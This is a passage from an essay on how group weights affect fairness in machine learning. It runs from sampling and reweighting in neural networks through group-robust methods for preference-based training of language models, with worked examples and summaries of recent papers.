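In the one-number model, suppose that outcomes have a variance of 100 within each group. The target under uniform weights is θ = 5, but the estimate from this sample has a standard error of about 0.5. If the estimate were 5.5, A would have an excess risk of 30.25 and B would have 20.25, when the developer intended 25 for both. The uniformly weighted total would be 25.25, close to its minimum of 25, so anyone who checked only the total would think that training had come very close to its goal.

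With very little data, the weights that reflect how much a developer cares about each group may not be the best ones to train with. Suppose there are ten examples, nine from A and one from B. Uniform weights still give θ = 5 on average, but the variance of the estimate adds an average of 27.8 to the uniformly weighted total. Proportional weights give θ = 1 on average, which adds 16, and their variance adds only 10, so they do slightly better, adding 26 in all. A weight of about 0.29 on B does better than either, adding 18.4. Someone who cared equally about the two groups would therefore do better to put much less than half the weight on B when training on this sample, because giving half the weight to a single example makes the estimate too variable.

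### The cost of estimating a compromise

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, which Alireza Fallah, Michael Jordan and Annie Ulichney released in August 2025 and revised in October 2026, works out this problem for linear regression with two groups. In each group the outcome is a linear function of people's features plus noise, but the coefficients differ between groups. A planner chooses the group weights and has to use one linear model for everyone. Because she has only a sample, her weighted total is higher than it would be if she knew the whole population. Fallah and colleagues call this increase the welfare loss from estimation.

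The two groups rarely share that loss evenly. Near the minimum of the weighted total, a small error in the model raises the total only in proportion to the square of the error. But neither group is at its own minimum, so each group's risk changes in proportion to the error itself, rising for one and falling for the other, as in the example with θ = 5.5. Fallah and colleagues prove that in large samples, under simplifying assumptions about the features, each group has nearly a 50% chance of having a lower risk than the planner intended. The two groups can't both gain, because the weighted total would then be below its minimum.

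These gains and losses depend on which examples happen to be in the sample. Averaged over many samples, estimation error raises risk more in the group whose features vary more widely. For example, a slightly wrong coefficient on income causes larger errors in a group whose incomes are more spread out. In a simulation with 15 features and 30 examples from each group, the features' standard deviation was 2.5 times as large in one group, and estimation raised that group's risk by more. In a second simulation, the features were equally spread out, but there were 50 examples from one group and 30 from the other. The two risks rose by about the same amount because the groups share a model, so scarce data on either group raises the risk for both.

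Estimation can also change which weights the model reflects. In another simulation, Fallah and colleagues found the point on the true frontier nearest to each estimated model, then identified the weight that would have produced that point. Low weights came out higher than the planner had chosen and high weights came out lower, so a planner who wanted to favour one group strongly got a model that favoured it less than intended.

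### Which group to sample

If the planner can decide whom to collect data on, she can reduce the loss without changing her weights. In the simplest version of the rule that Fallah and colleagues derive, the number of examples from each group should be proportional to

group's weight × noise in its outcomes × spread of its features

where noise and spread are both standard deviations. The rule closely resembles one that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for surveys, which samples each part of a population in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the answers there. In the one-number model there are no features, so with uniform weights and equal noise the best split of 1,000 examples is 500 from each group. The effective sample size is then the full 1,000. If B's outcomes had twice the standard deviation of A's, the best split would be 333 from A and 667 from B.

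This version of the rule requires the planner to know how the features are distributed. A lender may know this if it has application forms from everyone but repayment records for only a few borrowers. Fallah and colleagues show that the planner then minimizes the worst-case loss by fitting a separate regression to each group and combining the two using the feature distribution. In a simulation of this case, the loss was lowest when about 71% of the examples came from the first group, close to the rule's value of 73%.

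When the planner has to learn about the features from the same small sample, it needs to sample more evenly if the groups are very different. The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where the best shared coefficient is an average of the two groups' own best coefficients, each weighted by the group's weight times the average square of its feature. Suppose the group weights are uniform, the average squares are both 1, and the best coefficients are 0 in A and 10 in B, so the best shared coefficient is 5. If the sample overstates A's average square by 20%, the estimate falls to about 4.5, even if the planner knows both groups' coefficients exactly. If the best coefficients were 4.9 and 5.1, the same error would move the estimate by less than 0.01.

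The compromise depends on the ratio of the two groups' average squares, so a 20% error in either average does similar damage, whichever group has the larger weight. This favours learning about both groups equally well. Fallah and colleagues prove that this part of the loss grows with the square of the distance between the groups' coefficients, and that equal samples minimise their bound on it when both groups' features have similarly light tails. In their simulations, the best share of samples for a group moved from roughly its weight towards one half as the groups' coefficients grew further apart. A planner who gave A a weight of 0.9 might still want nearly as many examples from B as from A.

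The rules come from bounds on the loss and assume that every example costs the same, but members of a small group are often harder to find. With uniform weights and equal noise in the one-number model, if an example from B costs four times as much as one from A, it is best to buy half as many from B as from A.

### More data or more weight?

In 2021, Rolf and colleagues had already treated the make-up of a training set as a choice, by modelling how a group's error falls with the number of its own examples and with the total number. Fallah and colleagues also separate this choice from the choice of weights. The weights set how much each group's errors matter, and the sample determines how much the planner knows about each group, so she can collect extra data on a group without giving it any priority.

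| Examples from A and B | Weights on A and B | Intended θ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 100 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 900, 100 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 360 |
| 500, 500 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 610 |
| 500, 500 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 1,000 |

Changing the sample does not change the intended θ, provided the developer sets the weights explicitly. A developer who collects 500 examples from each group and then trains without weights has switched to uniform group weights, perhaps without meaning to.

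Extra data and extra weight also affect precision in opposite ways. Suppose a developer has 900 examples from group A and 100 from group B, wants uniform weights, and can label 100 more examples. Labeling them from A would raise the effective sample size from 360 to 364, while labeling them from B would raise it to 655. Raising B's weight further instead would lower the effective sample size, because the result would depend more heavily on the same 100 people. Copying B's records until there are 900 of them adds no information, so the effective size stays at 360. Discarding 800 of A's examples to balance the groups reduces it to 200.

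More data can't substitute for the choice of weights. Even with unlimited data, proportional weights would give θ = 1 and leave B with an excess risk of 81. More examples help a developer reach the intended compromise, but they don't lower B's excess risk at that compromise.

### When a network fits every example

A large neural network can have more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples, and can then fit every example. If it predicts every training outcome exactly, every squared loss is zero, so the weighted total is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0, as it would be with any other weights. The network might still be wrong about 30% of new members of B, but there are no training errors left to weight.

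Classifiers usually train with a logarithmic loss that shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so weights keep some influence for a while. An example's margin is the amount by which the network's scores favour the right answer. Once the margin is large, the loss is roughly e^(−margin), and giving the example a weight of 9 has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 9, or about 2.2. That reduction is significant when margins are around 3 but negligible when they are around 300. If the network can separate all the examples, further training keeps increasing the margins, and the boundary between the classes drifts towards where it would have ended up without weights, as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

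Weights affect larger models less than smaller ones, according to a summary of earlier research in *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025). Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton reported this problem in 2019 from experiments with deep networks, and Shiori Sagawa and colleagues investigated it further in 2020. Zhai (2025) goes further in *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis mainly about how large models learn representations, and concludes that reweighting examples usually doesn't work as expected when a model is used on data that differ from its training data.

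One response, which Ganesh Kini and colleagues proposed in 2021, is to adjust the scores instead of the loss. If training multiplies the margin required for a small class, the adjustment grows with the margins and doesn't fade.

Another is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large parameters. The usual form is called weight decay, which is unrelated to group weights. The penalty stops the network from increasing its margins indefinitely, and a strong enough one stops it from fitting every example. Some training loss then remains in each group, and the group weights determine how training trades off one group's loss against another's. The network fits the training data less well, which may or may not make its predictions for new people worse.

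### Stopping early

Weights can also affect the result if training stops before the network has fitted everything. Suppose a flexible version of the one-number model has a separate prediction for each group. Each prediction eventually reaches the best value for its group, whatever the weights, but the weights set how fast it gets there. With very small steps, the fraction of the original distance left after time t is e^(−2νt), where ν is the group's weight. Under proportional weights, at t = 1, A has 17% of its distance left and B has 82%. Under uniform weights, both have 37% left. By t = 30, even B under proportional weights has only about 0.2% left, so the choice of weights makes almost no difference.

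In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) found the same pattern in a real network. They trained a small image classifier on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without class weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare digits apart until step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, its improvement across all these distinctions was balanced by step 70. Accuracy on new images of the rare digits also rose much earlier.

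To explain this, they analysed a simplified network with squared loss, in which training can adjust the internal representation of each example freely. Let R be the size of a common class divided by the size of a rare one. The network learns each distinction at a speed that depends on how many examples support it, so without weights it learns to separate the common classes about √R times as fast as the rare ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size nearly cancel the difference. Zhao and Thrampoulidis measure the delay between the first and last distinctions as a multiple of the time the first one takes:

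| R | Delay without weights | Delay with square-root weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.29 |

With these weights, the delay never exceeds about 0.41, however rare the small classes are. Both columns have the same end point because the simplified network eventually fits every label.

The stopping time is therefore part of the weighting scheme. Two developers who use the same weights but stop at step 70 and step 700 may serve the small classes quite differently, so a report that gives only the weights is incomplete. The right stopping time also depends on the data. When the rare digits were 0 and 1, which are easy to tell apart, the weighted network classified them correctly from the start, but it took longer when they were 2 and 3. The analysis covers only the training examples, and its classes are outcomes rather than groups of people.

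### Retraining the last layer

A third approach keeps the features the large network has learned and retrains only its last layer, a linear model that turns those features into a prediction. This layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often can't fit every example, and the group weights again affect what it learns. The developer usually retrains it on data held back from the original training.

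Retraining the last layer on held-back data tends to help the worst-served group even when those data are as unbalanced as the rest. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found evidence that it helps because the held-back set has a better balance of groups. They had first suspected that the fresh data undid a tendency of long-trained networks to squeeze each class into a tight cluster. They also show that two recent retraining methods, CB-LLR and AFR, balance the groups implicitly. Some of the apparent success of retraining therefore comes from changing the group weights.

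Stromberg and colleagues ask how large the weight should be in the last layer. Their theory concerns class weights, where one outcome is rarer than the other. The usual practice is to multiply the loss of each minority example by r, the size of the majority class divided by the size of the minority class, which gives the two classes equal total weight. They show that this is too little when the layer has many parameters for the amount of data. The weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

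r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

where π is the minority's share of the examples and δ is the number of parameters per example. For a minority of 20%, r is 4, and the results are:

| Parameters per example | Weight that equalises the errors |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.4 or more | none |

The extra weight makes up for overfitting. Training pulls the boundary in proportion to the errors on the training examples, but a model partly memorises those examples, especially the ones with large weights, so its errors on them are smaller than its errors on new cases. In the case with 0.2 parameters per example, the equations imply that at a weight of 7 the model's typical miss on a minority training example is half its typical miss on a new minority case, while for the majority the ratio is seven eighths. The minority's pull is then 0.2 × 7 × 1/2 = 0.7 and the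 majority's is 0.8 × 1 × 7/8 = 0.7, so they balance when the two groups' errors on new cases are equal.

The same reasoning explains the threshold. As δ approaches 2π, the model fits the minority examples almost perfectly, and multiplying their near-zero error by a larger weight no longer helps. If 200 of 1,000 examples are in the minority, no weight equalises the errors once the layer has 400 parameters, twice the number of minority examples. Larger weights still lower the minority's error, but never to the majority's level.

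### What equal errors cost

The formula assumes two round, equally spread clouds of data, squared loss, and large numbers of both parameters and examples. Within those assumptions one can also calculate the error rates. Take a minority of 20%, 0.2 parameters per example, and clouds whose centres are four standard deviations apart:

| Method | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| no weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
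| weight of 4 | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| discarding majority examples until the classes are equal | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Stromberg and colleagues write that in a simulation with these settings the larger weight strongly outperforms the usual one. By their equations, though, raising the weight from 4 to 7 lowers the minority's error by less than 0.2 percentage points and raises the majority's by 1.4, so almost all the equality comes from extra errors in the majority. The larger weight also shrinks the effective sample size from 640 to about 457 per 1,000 examples, which makes the whole boundary less accurate. A developer who wanted to help the minority, and didn't value equality for its own sake, would have little reason to go beyond 4 here. The last row shows much more clearly that weighting is better than discarding data, which also equalises the errors but leaves both classes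 with far higher error rates.

They acknowledge that their formula can overcorrect when the classes are easy to separate. When the clouds are more than a certain distance apart, using no weights gives a lower worst-class error than the formula does, although all the errors are then very small.

Their image experiments test the formula where its assumptions fail. One task was to recognise straight hair in photographs of celebrities, 21% of whom had it. Another was to tell aeroplanes from trucks in a set of images that was 9% aeroplanes. They fine-tuned a standard network, then retrained its last layer on samples as small as 20 images, repeating each retraining ten times. They counted only the dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the network's internal features, three for hair and two for aeroplanes, because most of the features carried almost no information.

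With 20 images, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 for straight hair, compared with the usual ratio of 3.8, and about 21 for aeroplanes, compared with 10. In both tasks the formula's weight gave a lower worst-class error than the usual ratio, though the aeroplane results were noisy because a sample of 20 contained only one or two aeroplanes. The threshold also appeared in a task with deer and horses, where the minority was 17% of the images and the data had nine effective dimensions. The formula has no solution for 20 images in that task, and the two error rates didn't meet even at a weight of 60. Stromberg and colleagues describe counting the effective dimensions as a rough procedure, and the recommended weight depends heavily on the count.

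These numbers don't transfer directly to groups of people. Giving aeroplanes more weight shifts the boundary so that the classifier labels more images as aeroplanes, which lowers the error rate on aeroplanes. But group B contains both people who will repay a loan and people who won't, so no single shift of the boundary helps all of them. Stromberg and colleagues note that their framework could include group weights, but they derive the formula only for classes. The qualitative lesson probably carries over, because when a model has memorised B's training examples, its errors on them will understate its errors on new people from B, whatever the outcome.

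### Fine-tuning language models

The same difficulties arise when people fine-tune language models, which have far more parameters than there are training examples. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to label messages between patients and clinicians, using only 448 messages for training. The groups were nine categories of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and two of them accounted for more than 65% of the labels.

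They compared ordinary fine-tuning with group DRO, the worst-group method for neural networks, on four Llama models. Group DRO raised the F1 score for the nine categories from 79.2 to 80.0 on the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, but lowered it on all three smaller models, by 1.9 points on average. On the model with 3 billion parameters, group DRO reduced the average loss across the categories from 0.328 to 0.301, yet F1 fell by 2.1 points. The weights act on the group losses, so a developer who tracked only those losses would have concluded that group DRO had improved the model.

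Fodeh and colleagues attribute much of the damage to noise. Each training step includes only a few messages, so a category's loss in that step is a poor measure of how hard the category is. Their method averages each category's loss over time, raises the weights only of categories that stay difficult, caps the increase, and never lowers an easier category's weight below normal. F1 rose by between 1.1 and 2.2 points on the three larger Llama models and barely changed on the smallest. Across eight models from three families, validation loss was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning in 70 of 72 combinations of model and category. When they removed the cap and the protection for easier categories on the 3-billion model, F1 fell by about half a point instead of rising.

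Regularisation also mattered. Making weight decay ten times as strong lowered the validation loss in all nine categories and narrowed the range between the best and worst from about 0.12 to 0.08, which is a reduction of a third rather than the rough halving reported. This fits the explanation that extra weight on a difficult group is wasted if it only leads the model to memorise that group's few examples.

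Papers in this area define groups in different ways. *RobustDebias* (2026) applies worst-group training to reduce bias in language models and groups sentences by topic, such as gendered language or religious terms. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty. A method that protects the hardest category of text doesn't necessarily protect any group of people, because a minority that the model serves badly may be spread thinly across all the categories.

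### Choosing weights by their results

If the intended weights don't produce the intended errors, a developer can search for weights that do. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, compared such a search with equal weights and with a standard formula. For each combination of group and outcome, the formula takes the number of people expected if group and outcome were unrelated and divides it by the actual number. In a small example about promotions in a fire department, 3 of 10 candidates are Hispanic and 6 of the 10 won promotion, so one would expect 1.8 promoted Hispanic candidates. Only one Hispanic candidate was promoted, and that candidate gets a weight of 1.8.

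The search used a genetic algorithm, which started with sets of random weights between 0 and 2, with one weight for each combination of group and outcome. It trained a model with each set and scored the models on both predictive performance and fairness. It then mixed and slightly altered the best sets and repeated the process. Across eleven datasets, the search could find better trade-offs than either alternative, but how often it did so depended strongly on the measures it optimised. It did better than both alternatives on both measures most often when those measures were accuracy and the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions.

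Weights found this way are settings, like the size of a training step. A weight of 1.7 on B's examples may simply be the value that worked for this network on this dataset, and it doesn't measure how much the developer thinks B's errors matter. The developer makes that value judgement when choosing the measures that guide the search, and so should have to defend those measures rather than the weights.

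Searching over weights also needs data that training hasn't used. For linear regression, Fallah and colleagues bound the gap between intended and actual risks for every weight at once, so a planner may look at many fitted models before choosing one. But the bound shrinks only with the square root of each group's sample size, and the smaller group tends to contribute most of it. A small group also makes the results harder to check. If a developer holds back a fifth of the 1,000 examples, only about 20 of them come from B, and a measured error rate of 0.30 in B has a standard error of about 0.10. A test on 20 people could easily miss the 0.12 difference between Models 1 and 2 in B.

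## Group weights in language models trained on human preferences

Developers ask people which chatbot answers they prefer because no later outcome shows whether an answer should have been shorter or more cautious, in the way that a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. An error for group B is then a disagreement with B's own judgement, and the group weights determine whose judgement the model follows when the groups disagree.

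### How comparisons become weights

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to a prompt and a person, called an annotator, picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, or reward, such that

chance that answer 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward 1 − reward 2))

Two answers with equal rewards are each predicted to win half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 is predicted to win 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

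Suppose 60% of group A and 10% of group B prefer a short answer to a detailed one. If A supplies 90% of the comparisons and B the rest, the short answer wins 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55% of them and gets the higher reward. If B's share of the comparisons is w, the short answer wins a fraction 0.6 − 0.5w, so the detailed answer gets the higher reward once w exceeds 0.2. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues derive the general rule in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) that a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback.

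That share is counted in comparisons rather than people. If each member of B made 20 comparisons and each member of A made 10, B's weight would be 0.18 instead of 0.1. People with the time and willingness to make more comparisons therefore get more influence.

The last stage of training then exaggerates the result. In theory, the best model under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by e^(difference in reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the short answer wins 55% of comparisons, its reward is 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, a model that started out writing both answers equally often would then write the short one 88% of the time.

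Chakraborty and colleagues trained reward models on simulated annotators, played by GPT-4, from two groups with different preferences. They varied the ratio of the groups and measured how often the reward model agreed with each. The last column below recalculates the average using the training ratio:

| Majority to minority | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority | Average over groups | Average over people |
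|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

At a ratio of 10:1, the reward model agrees with the minority less often than chance. A developer who tested it on people in the same ratio would not notice this, because average agreement across people is as high as at 1:1. The simulation is too small and artificial to predict the size of the effect in a real chatbot, but it illustrates how a developer could miss it.

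### Equal weight for each group

The simplest alternative is to minimise

sum over groups of (1 / number of groups) × average loss on that group's comparisons

where the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the choice the annotator made. In the example, the short answer's share falls to 35%, so the detailed answer gets the higher reward.

Data from real annotators provide some evidence that the usual weighting hides poor service to small groups. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that record annotators' backgrounds. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference comparisons, without a reward model. For each test comparison, they computed a margin, the log-probability of the answer the annotator preferred minus that of the other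 answer.

They then compared the micro-average of the margins over all comparisons with the macro-average over education groups. Margins varied widely between education groups in both datasets, and groups with few comparisons tended to have margins below both averages. The test used 425 comparisons from each dataset, and very few came from the smallest groups. Those groups may well be badly served, but there is too little data to measure precisely how badly.

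Imai and colleagues propose MixDPO, a remedy that needs no group labels. Ordinary DPO assumes that everyone's choices respond equally sharply to a difference in quality, so a common but weak preference can outweigh a rare but strong one. MixDPO instead learns a distribution of how sharply choices respond. On PRISM, with a larger model, both averages of the margin rose, and the model's win rate against a version without preference training rose from 51% to 60% or 62%, depending on the type of distribution. But on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, one of the two distribution types lowered the win rate from 69% to 58%.

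Strength of preference is worth measuring, since Harsanyi's observer would also care how much each person gains or loses. But MixDPO assumes that people share one idea of quality and differ only in how strongly they respond to it, so it can't settle a dispute in which A wants short answers and B wants detailed ones.

### Serving the least satisfied group

Chakraborty and colleagues apply the worst-group idea to rewards. They train a separate reward model for each group, then choose the language model that maximises

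lowest average reward of any group − β × distance from the starting model

At each step, their algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the language model to raise that reward. If nobody has recorded the annotators' groups, the algorithm groups people by which reward model best predicts their choices, retrains the reward models, and repeats. *MPO* (2025) relates this max-min training to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make that sum as small as possible.

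The max-min objective has a problem with rewards that it doesn't have with error rates, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding the same amount to all of a group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but it can change which answer training favours. Suppose group A's rewards are 3 for the short answer and 1 for the detailed one, and group B's are 0 and 1. The lower of the two groups' rewards is 0 for the short answer and 1 for the detailed one, so max-min training favours the detailed answer. Adding 2 to both of B's rewards doesn't change how much B prefers the detailed answer, but the lower rewards become 2 for the short answer and 1 for the detailed one, so max-min training now favours the short answer. The groups' rewards therefore have to be put on a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine which group's preferred answer training favours.

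In one of the simulations, answers from the max-min model beat those of the starting model 60% of the time by the second group's standards. Training with a single reward model gave a win rate of 45% when that group was outnumbered ten to one, and 52% when the groups were equal in size. The 52% figure is the fairer comparison because the max-min model seems to have been trained on evenly divided data. GPT-4 judged the answers on only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about seven points.

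Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested what happens when the minority supplies less of the data. In one task, models wrote film reviews. The simulated majority wanted them short, and the minority cared mostly about a positive tone but also about length. In the other, models solved school mathematics problems. Both groups valued correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanation. The table gives the minority's average score for max-min training and for their own method, SharedRep:

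| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the minority's true preferences would score 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics. On the reviews, max-min training works steadily less well for the minority as its share of the data shrinks. Even if the objective puts all its weight on the minority, training is limited by what the minority's reward model has learned from few comparisons.

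SharedRep gives the groups' reward models a common layer, so the majority's comparisons also help the model learn what both groups value. This helped most when the minority was very small. The results were less consistent in mathematics, where max-min training did worst with a 5% minority, not a 1% minority, and beat SharedRep at 15% and 20%. Both tasks use invented preferences that partly overlap, so the results illustrate the problem of scarce data but don't establish how large a minority must be to avoid it.

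### Weights that change during training

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use losses instead of rewards. They minimise

largest average loss on any group's comparisons

The method trains the language model directly on the comparisons and raises a group's weight as its losses accumulate. This avoids the problem of adding a constant to a group's rewards. But like other worst-group methods, it can put too much weight on a group that is hard to predict, which here means a group whose members often disagree with each other.

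They also add the group's name to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers. This removes much of the conflict, provided the model is told which group is asking.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from five countries, with 712 questions for Japan and 309 for China. Weights proportional to the data would give Japan more than twice China's influence, although China has over ten times as many people. The method lowered the largest loss among the countries and narrowed the gap between them. It raised the weights of the second and fifth groups, which were Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries. Japan, which had the most data, would then be among the worst served. Equal weights would have given Japan less influence than proportional weights.

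For each question, the training data treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so people who chose any other answer had no influence. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little benefit when groups are equally large and equally easy to learn.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, try to help the worst-served group without ignoring the others. Their method keeps a running average of how well the model has matched each group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets

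weight of group g proportional to e^((1 − running average for g) / 0.1)

Training then maximises

log of the average over groups of e^(weight of g × reward from g)

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the groups' rewards on each question are already very similar, the method switches to a plain average.

If the two finished models from the bank example were stages in training, Model 1, which agrees with A 90% of the time and with B 70%, would lead the method to give B a weight of 0.88. Model 2 agrees with A 86% of the time and with B 82%. If every question showed that small a gap, the method would weight the groups equally. With two groups, it switches from equal to unequal weights when the gap between their scores reaches about a fifth of their average score. None of these weights depends on group size.

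Srewa and colleagues compared the method with equal group weights and with a rule that always uses the lowest reward. They used three small language models and two opinion surveys, one international and one American. With the method, the worst-served group's score was up to 28% higher than with equal weights, and the average score was usually higher than with the lowest-reward rule. In one test of the smallest model, though, the lowest-reward rule gave a higher average, 0.823 against 0.780.

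The groups' judgements in these tests came from another model that predicts survey answers, so the results measure how well training can match those predictions, not whether anyone preferred the chatbot. The American groups also overlap. A white Republican man from the South, for example, belongs to four of them. Srewa and colleagues criticise plain averaging for favouring majorities, but their plain average counts groups equally, so any majority it favours is a majority of the listed groups and depends on who chose them.

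### Juries with a stated make-up

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, leave the choice of weights until after training. Their system learns to predict how each individual annotator would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system fills the seats at random from annotators who fit. It repeats the draw many times and returns

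median over the sampled juries of the average score that each jury's members would give

For yes-or-no labels, each jury takes a majority vote instead.

Seats on the jury work like group weights, but their effect depends on how the jurors' ratings are combined. Suppose members of A would rate a comment 0.5 for toxicity and members of B would rate it 2.5, on a scale where 1 or more counts as toxic. B needs three of the twelve seats to get the comment labelled toxic if the scores are averaged, but seven if each juror votes yes or no and the majority decides.

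Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments, each labelled by five of 17,280 annotators, who disagreed about 36% of the time. They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. These juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. Using them changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury therefore matters, but this result doesn't establish that the new labels were better, because the dispute is about which labels are right.

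Gordon and colleagues argue for favouring jurors who have more at stake in a topic or may know more about it. Women and Black people are common targets of online harassment, and members of the LGBTQ+ community may recognise a transphobic comment that others miss. These reasons vary with the topic. The system can reserve seats for women when a comment concerns women and for other people when it doesn't, which a fixed training weight can't do. A jury is also easier to question than a training weight because anyone can read its make-up. The system still needs enough annotators from each group, and users can't select groups with too few.

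### Avoiding a single weighting

If group A wants short answers and group B wants detailed ones, the obvious solution is to give each group what it wants. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on average preferences serves a user who doesn't exist. Experts and beginners need different explanations, and a compromise may suit neither. She cites gains of 15–30% from personalisation on a benchmark of such tasks.

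*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation with 60 artificial raters, 20 each who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Using separate reward models for the clusters raised agreement from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The paper describes the problem as a majority dominating minorities, but all three groups were the same size, so the simulation instead illustrates that one reward model can fit conflicting tastes badly even without a majority.

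Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a small set of reward models that needs no group labels. Each reward model has a weight, and training minimises

average over pairs of answers of (total weight of the reward models that prefer answer 1 − share of annotators who prefer answer 1)²

The developer then trains a separate language model with each reward model. The developer can show users answers from all the models, merge the answers into one, let each user pick a model, or choose a model at random according to the group weights.

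If 70% of people prefer short answers and everyone gets one, 70% get what they want. If the system instead picks a short answer at random 70% of the time, the figure falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, although the minority now sometimes gets the long answers it prefers. If users choose for themselves, everyone can get what they want. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing what each user prefers, and random choice is a poor substitute unless variety is valuable in itself, as it may be in creative writing.

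The weights still follow the annotators' shares, so a group that supplied 10% of the judgements gets about 10% of the weight. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree sharply with most people while keeping a good match overall. Removing a model gives the views it represents a weight of zero. This may be sensible if the views are abhorrent, but disagreement with most people doesn't by itself distinguish an abhorrent view from an unusual one.

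Personalisation can't help when people have to share one result. A platform either leaves a post up or takes it down, for both its author and its target. A chatbot needs some policy on requests for help with weapons, and letting each user choose it would defeat its purpose. Gârbacea describes personalisation as an improvement for minorities that leaves the majority no worse off. That is plausible when a user chooses how long an explanation should be, but not when a user requests abuse about someone else, because the abuse harms a person other than the user.

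She accepts that personalised models need shared safety limits and lists filter bubbles and manipulation among the risks. Halpern and colleagues keep their set of models small partly to avoid echo chambers. Whoever sets the shared limits still has to choose group weights, and those limits cover the cases in which a mistake can do the most harm.

### Does a shared preference make a group?

Max-min training treats people who like short answers the same way as a linguistic minority or a religious community. The case for equal group weights is much weaker for people who like short answers, because they have no institutions to preserve and usually no history of mistreatment. If they are 10% of users, equal group weights give each of them nine times as much weight as anyone else merely because their taste is uncommon.

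The effect of equal weights also depends on how people are divided into groups, and the division is especially arbitrary when an algorithm sorts annotators by their choices. For example, a few people who want a chatbot to repeat a false medical claim could form their own cluster. If there were only two clusters, equal weights would give these people as much influence as everyone else combined, and max-min training could give them more.

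Social groups have the opposite weakness, since their members often disagree. Halpern and colleagues note that demographic traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They also cite earlier work showing that the percentage of people who prefer each answer isn't enough to identify groups with similar preferences. If half of all annotators prefer short answers and half prefer formal ones, these could be the same people or entirely different people. Raising B's weight in the example gives more influence to the 10% of its members who like short answers as well as the 90% who don't.

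A group has a better claim to extra weight when its members have more at stake and understand the issue better. If a comment attacks members of B, they bear the harm and may recognise a slur that others miss, which is a good reason to give them more seats on the jury even if they disagree about some cases. Members of B have no such claim as a group in a dispute about the length of an answer. Where the model can adapt, it should give each person the length they like. Where it can't, counting people equally and considering how much they care seems fairer than counting tastes equally.

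## Who may set the weights: law and participation

Ordinary training doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group, but most other weightings require sorting people by a feature such as race or sex. Discrimination law restricts how lenders and employers may use such features. Even where the law permits a choice of weights, developers may not be the right people to make it alone.

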